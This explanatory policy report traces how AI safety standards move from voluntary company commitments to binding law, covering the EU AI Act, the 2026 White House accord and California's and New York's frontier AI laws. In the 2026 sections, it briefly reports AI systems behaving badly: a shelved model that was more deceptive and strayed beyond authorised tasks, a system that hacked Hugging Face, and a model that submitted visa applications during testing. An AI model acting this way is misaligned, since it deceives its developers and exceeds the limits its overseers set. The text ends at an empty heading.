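# Mandatory and voluntary AI safety standards: how rules on frontier risk become binding, and what happens before they are enforced

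## What makes a safety standard voluntary or mandatory

An AI safety standard is a document that describes how to build, test or run an AI system so that it does not cause harm. Most of these standards are voluntary, so a company can ignore all or part of one without breaking the law. Some later become mandatory, for example when a government copies the content into a statute, refers to the document in a regulation, or refuses a licence to anyone who ignores it. This often takes years, and companies keep releasing new models in the meantime.

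Two current cases show the process at different stages. China plans a mandatory security standard for applications built on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through tools with some autonomy. The European Union's 2024 AI Act already puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products). Chinese and European officials use "standard" to mean different things, which causes a fair amount of confusion about both cases.

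### Standards and technical regulations

A law is a text adopted by a legislature, or by an authority acting with its permission, and it binds everyone within its scope whether or not they agreed to it. A guideline here is advice, usually official, on how to act. A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own conduct. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* repeats the usual definition of a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that contains rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use".

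That definition leaves open whether compliance is required. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on trade in goods, uses "standard" only for documents "with which compliance is not mandatory". It uses "technical regulation" for a document that lays down product characteristics or production methods and requires compliance. The two could contain identical tests. According to the Lao Trade Portal's guidance for importers, *Technical Regulations*, failing a test keeps goods off the market only if the test is in a technical regulation.

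Many others use "standard" more broadly than the treaty does. According to a note in the agreement, the two big international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, use the word for both voluntary and mandatory documents. So does China, whose national standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory, GB/T if they are recommended and GB/Z if they are technical guidance only. Under the treaty, a GB standard is therefore a technical regulation. Wu and Liu (2026), in *Technical Regulations under WTO/TBT Agreement*, found that 1,770 of the 2,205 measures China notified to the WTO under the treaty between May 2002 and July 2025 were mandatory national standards.

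Wu and Liu also pin down where the compulsion comes from. A provision in China's Standardization Law requires people to implement mandatory standards, and the standard itself only supplies the content of that duty. Without the provision, the same pages would be advice. (The treaty excludes services, and many AI models reach users as online services. Its vocabulary is handy for AI rules, but its obligations may not reach all of them.)

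### Degrees of bindingness

Safety standards range from voluntary to mandatory, depending on who decides whether a company has complied and what happens if it has not.

A company's own promise is the least binding kind of standard, because even an extensive one can leave no outsider with the standing to object. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update that November, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", a policy on how the company will test, monitor and control its most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required, but objects that the same laboratory defines safety, tests itself and interprets the results.

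Official guidance carries the authority of the state but creates no duty to comply. TC260, the national technical committee that drafts most of China's AI security standards, has issued a practice guide on deploying and using AI agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes guides in that series as practical guidance rather than binding regulation. A company faces no penalty for ignoring one, but can learn from it what officials consider good practice.

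A recommended standard goes through a more formal process. Standards bodies that have accepted the WTO treaty's code of good practice must normally give interested parties at least 60 days to comment on a draft. Nobody has to follow the finished standard, but a customer can require it in a contract, and it then binds whoever signed.

Some standards give legal protection to those who follow them. In the EU, these are called harmonised standards, and European standards bodies draft them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the company broke the law. The protection starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published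 a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the law's requirements.

Compulsion is stronger where a regulator demands evidence that a company meets a standard before granting a licence or accepting a filing. The standard can stay voluntary on paper, but a company that can't provide the evidence has to stay out of the market. Some Chinese documents come close to this. Morrison Foerster lists TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services among "non-mandatory technical standards". But the document sets out requirements for security assessments, which Chinese regulations require of AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator for those services and also oversees TC260.

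The most binding kind of standard is a rule backed by penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It uses these powers through its AI Office, which supervises such models.

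The EU's Code of Practice shows how a voluntary document can come close to being compulsory. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is optional, but the duties apply either way. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a provider of one of the most capable models that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, which can also fine it. The harmonised standards now in preparation cover a different part of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, so in practice these providers must choose between the Code and a method of their own. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code is still legally weaker than a harmonised standard,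 because signing it brings no presumption of conformity.

### Eight dates in the life of a rule

In a headline, a rule "takes effect" can refer to any of several dates, and a company's position differs at each. Under a hypothetical rule, before a developer releases an AI model, an outside laboratory must test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and the developer must keep the results. A hypothetical developer, Alder, already sells a model called A1 and plans to release A2 in summer 2029.

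| Date | What happens | What Alder must do | What Alder risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announcement**, 1 February 2027 | The government states that it will write the rule. | Nothing. | Preparing for a text that later changes, or waiting and finding every laboratory booked. |
| **Draft**, 1 September 2027 | The ministry publishes a proposed text and invites comments. | Nothing, though it may comment. | Missing its best chance to object to a test that does not work. |
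| **Adoption**, 1 March 2028 | Parliament approves the final text. | Nothing yet, but it now knows what the duty will be. | Signing contracts for A2 that leave no time for testing. |
| **Entry into force**, 1 April 2028 | The text becomes law. Its duties do not apply yet. | Nothing. | No penalty, only a late start. |
| **Application**, 1 April 2029 | The duty begins to bind newly released models. | Have A2 tested before release and keep the results. | Breaking the law. No authority can fine it yet, but customers may walk away and, in some legal systems, sue. |
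| **Enforcement**, 1 April 2030 | An authority may now investigate and punish breaches. | Keep complying, and answer the authority's questions. | A fine, or an order to withdraw A2. |
| **End of grandfathering**, 1 April 2031 | The exemption for models already on sale in April 2029 runs out. | Have A1 tested, or stop selling it. | The same penalties, now for A1 as well. |
| **First sanction**, 10 November 2031 | The authority fines a developer for the first time. | Nothing new. | If the fine is Alder's, money and reputation. If it is a rival's, learning that Alder has read the rule too generously. |

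Lead time is the time between the announcement of a rule and either its application or its enforcement, so a figure is unclear unless the writer says which. Alder has 26 months until the duty applies to A2 and 38 months until anyone can punish a breach. It has 50 months for A1 because of grandfathering, which is a later deadline or an exemption for products already on the market when a duty starts to apply. In Chinese practice, the time between the publication of a mandatory standard and the day it takes effect is called the transition period. It starts much later than lead time does, so a short transition period can follow a long and public drafting process.

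In the year between application and enforcement, Alder has a legal duty that no authority can yet enforce. Whether the authority can later punish Alder for what it did that year depends on how the legislature worded the rule. Lawmakers can avoid the gap by setting the same date for both, but the EU chose to have one. Companies with the most capable models had duties from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission explains that it could not enforce them until a year later.

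A legislature cannot set the date of the first sanction, and enforcement tends to begin with letters. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers started, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Professionals also confuse these dates. The law firm Kennedys wrote in *Transparency, copyright, security* that the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models "entered into force on 2 August 2025" and would apply from August 2026. The whole Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under *Article 113*, the chapter applied from 2 August 2025, and the article on fines would apply later. A provider that relied on the note would have thought it had another year before its obligations began. In an earlier version of its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*,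 the European Commission wrote that most of the Act's rules would "come into force" in August 2026, but the Act's term is "apply".

### Why rules for frontier risk are hard to write

Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The AI Act uses a related but broader term, systemic risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples, but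 also discrimination and disinformation at scale.

Rule-writers in older industries have more established standards and risk limits to draw on than those working on frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points to ISO 26262, the safety standard that car developers use, and to British regulations of 1992 that require offshore energy operators to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough to run. The paper finds a lack of relevant standards for frontier AI. Aviation and nuclear power also use explicit numerical limits on risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' frameworks typically have none.

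Part of the trouble is that the harms are rare. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is close to guesswork, and testing does not easily improve the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one use in a million, testers need about three million independent trials with no failures. (If each use fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is roughly 3/p.) The trials would also have to resemble real use, which includes skilled attackers searching for a request that causes a failure.

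The tests are also immature. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is hard to standardise, along with its dependence on data and its stochastic behaviour (the same input can produce different outputs). The WTO treaty favours requirements on performance over requirements on design, and a performance rule for a frontier model would be something like "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon". Such a rule depends on a reliable test of whether the model meets it. This is probably one reason Article 55 mostly regulates what the provider does, requiring it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Even so, Article 55 calls for evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools", and the *International AI Safety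 Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their own frameworks.

AI models change faster than standards committees work. The AI Act's drafters allowed for this in one place by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Technical standards have no such built-in adjustment. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and expected to publish their first harmonised standards for the Act in 2026. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators cited the late standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. Those standards are for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, where the harms are more familiar and there is more evidence than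 for frontier models.

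## What voluntary commitments have achieved

Since 2023, AI companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and hold back any they cannot make safe. They made most of these promises before any law required these measures. Researchers have since compared some of the promises with what the companies disclosed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide whether to stand by a promise that had become hard to keep.

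### What companies promised

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first large set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Both the administration and the companies treated the commitments as a step toward binding rules. In the fact sheet for the first round, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration announced that it would also develop an executive order and pursue legislation. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

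The companies made eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. The other five commitments are to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

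The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and its rivals. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Neither version assigned anyone to check compliance.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as a complement to work abroad, including a British summit on AI safety. At the next summit in that series, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Before the following summit, in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy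 a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

This is the most demanding promise any of these documents contains, and the company controls every part of it. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then describes the tests that would detect the capability and the safeguards that must be in place before the company goes further. The company can also amend the text at any time. (Some legislatures have since written parts of these frameworks into law.)

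In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with official backing. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, secure their data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles the American and Seoul texts, but the Chinese one emphasises good practice rather than thresholds at which a company must stop. The alliance cannot fine members that fall short of their promises.

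### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on any of these pledges. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the pledge, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

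The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%. The paper gives two different figures each for Palantir and Scale AI, all between 37% and 47%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

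| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do. Five published safety evaluations. |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. |
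| Share information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list. |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
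| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero. The average depends on Palantir, which has zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. |

Companies did best on commitments that cost little or helped their business. Describing a model's abilities helps advertise it, and joining a forum commits a company to little. Companies did worse on measures that cost money or invite criticism, including several that matter most for frontier risk, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights.

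The effect of signing is harder to determine. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places with an average of 74%, and the same doubt applies to them. The study did not compare signatories with similar companies that had not signed.

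A zero also does not prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Scores can also be too high. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment required only "protecting children", and almost any large company can cite some work that fits.

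In an earlier check, a year after the first companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and reporting. The two checks had broadly similar results, but both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

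### Promises under pressure in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but news broke on 28 September that it had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

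So a voluntary standard stopped a release by OpenAI, one of the leading companies. Several things probably helped. The tests came before the launch, and OpenAI was willing to act on a bad result. The loss was also limited, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny when it made the decision. One of its systems had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and its president was due at the White House the next day to sign a safety accord.

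OpenAI had behaved differently before the Hugging Face hack. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. No outsider could have compelled OpenAI to act in either case. Its behaviour may have depended more on how much attention it was under than on its written standards.

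Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the company frameworks, originally committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone while competitors continue. It argued that a careful company that paused by itself would let less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

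OpenAI lost weeks by shelving one model, while a pause in training could have lasted indefinitely for Anthropic, which had no way to make its rivals wait. Anthropic could also rewrite its own commitment, whereas no company can change a statute on its own authority.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure, including regular public reports on the risks from its models. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of one report in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far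 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Studies that score companies on public documents may therefore rate a company too high as well as too low.

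In this case, Anthropic kept its commitment to disclose. It let METR see confidential material and publish a critical verdict. But METR cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model, so its findings matter only as far as Anthropic, its customers or a government act on them.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive had the idea after a conversation at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft himself. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but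 neither company signed, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

The one-page accord calls for each company to adopt "robust internal controls" on its models, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The external audit is the most interesting part because the main weakness of the companies' frameworks is that the companies assess themselves.

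The accord had no deadlines when it was signed. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker, since companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

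The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing and 28 days after the companies agreed to it. That is very fast for regulation, but the tasks are small. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the company could meet every deadline before the auditor had examined any models.

A signatory that misses a deadline breaks no law and faces no fine. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the agreement's text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

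The task force is another source of pressure on companies. It had formally adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its first action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Days later, the task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that depends on good relations with the administration has reason to listen, although a later administration may care less.

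Companies also face pressure from the courts. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the AI's autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A missed deadline would not decide such a case, but a plaintiff could use it as evidence that a company knew what care was required and failed to take it. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies that deceive consumers about their practices, but Duball observes that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

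The last form of pressure is the threat of legislation. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For now the threat is weak because Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is deadlocked.

### The case for voluntary standards, and the case against

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while European standards bodies have spent more than three years on harmonised standards for the AI Act. The accord was quick partly because it left out almost everything that takes time to negotiate, such as definitions, tests and penalties, and even a short list of dates took another two months.

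Supporters also appeal to expertise. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. Wang and colleagues argue more persuasively that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. The people who know most about frontier models do mostly work for the companies that build them. Yet METR formed a detailed and critical view of Anthropic's evidence once it had access. Outsiders therefore lack knowledge partly because of what companies let them see, which a rule could change.

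Ease of revision is probably the best of the three arguments. A company can rewrite its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger, while a legislature needs longer to change a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technological change. But a company can weaken its framework just as easily, as Anthropic did, and it will be most tempted to do so when a safeguard begins to delay a valuable model. A law could require companies to publish and justify every change, which would keep much of the flexibility.

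The main objection to voluntary commitments is that competition discourages companies from keeping them. A company that delays a model bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk, and a rival may release something similar anyway. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. Joint pledges are meant to address this problem, since a company is more willing to bear a cost if its rivals bear it too. They can work only if each company can see that the others are complying. The 2023 commitments made that nearly impossible, and the accord will help only if rivals can see at least some of what auditors report.

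Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Defenders can reply that it brings in an outside auditor, as company accounts have long had, but in accounting the law sets what an audit must cover and who may carry it out. An AI company that chooses its auditor and agrees the questions with it can get a favourable report without being any safer.

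Voluntary standards also do not cover companies that do not sign them. This matters less when the signatories build most of the strongest models, as the accord's signatories do. But a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, and the companies most likely to stay out include those that would find the commitments hardest to keep. Refusing has little consequence for them. For example, the accord's deadlines do not apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed it.

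A voluntary pledge can also do harm if it persuades lawmakers that they need not act. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. But with Congress deadlocked, the likely alternative to the accord in 2026 was no new federal rule, so a pledge that gets outside auditors into six companies is an improvement. It might not be an improvement if it replaced a law that legislators were ready to pass.

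## How a voluntary practice is turned into a legal duty

Legislators who want to bind AI companies can usually adopt existing texts, such as the companies' own safety frameworks or guidance from standards bodies and government agencies. The choice of text matters because whoever wrote it often keeps some control over it after it becomes law.

### A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks

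California and New York both based their laws on the companies' voluntary frameworks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The act made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

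Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer decides what the framework contains. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks. But a company that breaks a safety promise in its published framework now breaks the law and can be penalized.

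According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), large developers must also update the framework every year, report their catastrophic risk assessments to the state and protect whistleblowers. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law omits the deployment ban and closely tracks California's SB 53, according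 to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, with amendments on 27 March 2026 |
| **Application date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Models covered** | Those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
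| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's June 2025 bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models based on training cost, with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law instead bases the fullest duties on revenue, so a company with low sales can spend heavily on a dangerous model and avoid most of those duties. The California Legislature acknowledged a similar gap in the findings of *California SB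 53* (2025), which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

The main weakness of this route is that the company writes the text a court would have to apply. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, so the allegation had no direct legal effect. Nobody can have broken New York's law yet, because its duties do not apply until January.

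A company can also keep its strongest commitments out of the legally binding document. Anthropic publishes one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The voluntary policy contained the promise to stop training, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

SB 53 also does not let officials stop a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argues that standard-setting and transparency may be too slow when a catastrophe is imminent, and that a federal law would need to include emergency powers.

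### A law that refers to an outside standard

A legislature or an agency can turn a voluntary standard into a legal duty by adopting a document that an expert committee writes and a standards body maintains. ASTM F963, a toy safety standard, was voluntary in the United States until Congress made it mandatory in a 2008 law.

If a law names one edition of a standard, the legal duty goes out of date when the committee revises the standard. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, adopted industry standards in bulk in 1971 and had to strike out hundreds of provisions in 1978. But if the law names whatever edition is current, a private committee can change people's legal duties without lawmakers voting on the change. Congress chose a compromise for toys, under which a revised standard becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejects it.

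There are few frontier AI standards for a law to name, so SB 53 refers to standards only weakly. It requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Legal protection for those who follow a code

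Following a voluntary code can also protect a company legally. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation and otherwise follows the generative AI guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST writes the guidance and the legislature gives it legal effect, but each company chooses whether to follow it. Companies also benefit from following the EU's Code of Practice and harmonised standards, though in different ways.

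The more liability a company faces, the stronger its reason to follow a code that gives it a legal defence. The Texas law mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage suicide, so few frontier developers are likely to need its defence. But where liability is heavy, a weak code does more damage, because a careless company can follow it to the letter and escape responsibility for a harm the code's drafters never considered.

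### A recommended standard reissued as mandatory

Sometimes a government publishes advice, watches how companies respond and then turns some of it into law. In 2018 the British government issued a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Since April 2024, three of them have been mandatory. Manufacturers may not use a universal default password, must tell people how to report security flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

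An inspector can easily check all three. The rest of the code included advice such as minimising "exposed attack surfaces", which is sensible but hard to turn into an offence. Drafters of voluntary guidance can write "should" and leave the details to the reader, but drafters of a mandatory version have to specify exactly what would break the law. The parts of a frontier framework that matter most, such as judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, may be the hardest to turn into legal duties.

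China can make a voluntary practice legally binding more easily than most countries, because its state system issues both recommended and mandatory national standards. It has already turned guidance on labelling AI-generated content into a mandatory standard.

### Standards imposed through licences and public contracts

A government can leave a standard voluntary but refuse to buy from anyone who ignores it. US agencies do this with cloud services, which must meet NIST's security controls under the FedRAMP programme. The buyer decides what counts as compliance, and a company that does not want the government's business can ignore the standard. Purchasing conditions also change with the administration. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", which have little to do with frontier risk.

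A licensing requirement can apply to everyone in the market. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, did not let the evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's plan, found that most of what the system needed to function did not exist yet and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

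That applies at least as much to Anthropic's plan, because a regulator that can block a model's deployment needs testers who understand the model as well as its developers do. Without them, it has to rely on the company. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

### What prompts legislators to act

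Disasters often lead to new safety laws. Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. With frontier AI, a demonstration of a model's capabilities was enough to change minds. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. For months before, Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and mainly tried to override state safety laws.

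Legislators also find it easier to require something that companies already do. Most of the largest developers had published safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53, so they could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign laws and found that the same measures kept appearing, including a safety framework, public disclosure of it and a risk assessment. The drawback is that such laws tend to require what companies have already found affordable. Companies have less practice with costlier precautions, such as protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service, so these are harder to write into law.

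Some companies ask to be regulated. A developer that already pays for outside evaluation would like its rivals to pay too, which is one reason to read such requests carefully. But a company can also sincerely want to be more cautious and fear losing its position if it acts alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that would go beyond California's and New York's by requiring regular risk reports and a published review by an independent evaluator.

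Finally, laws that differ from place to place create pressure for a common standard. New York amended its RAISE Act to align more closely with California's law, which may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Trump administration wants a single federal standard instead.

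### The federal attempt to override state laws

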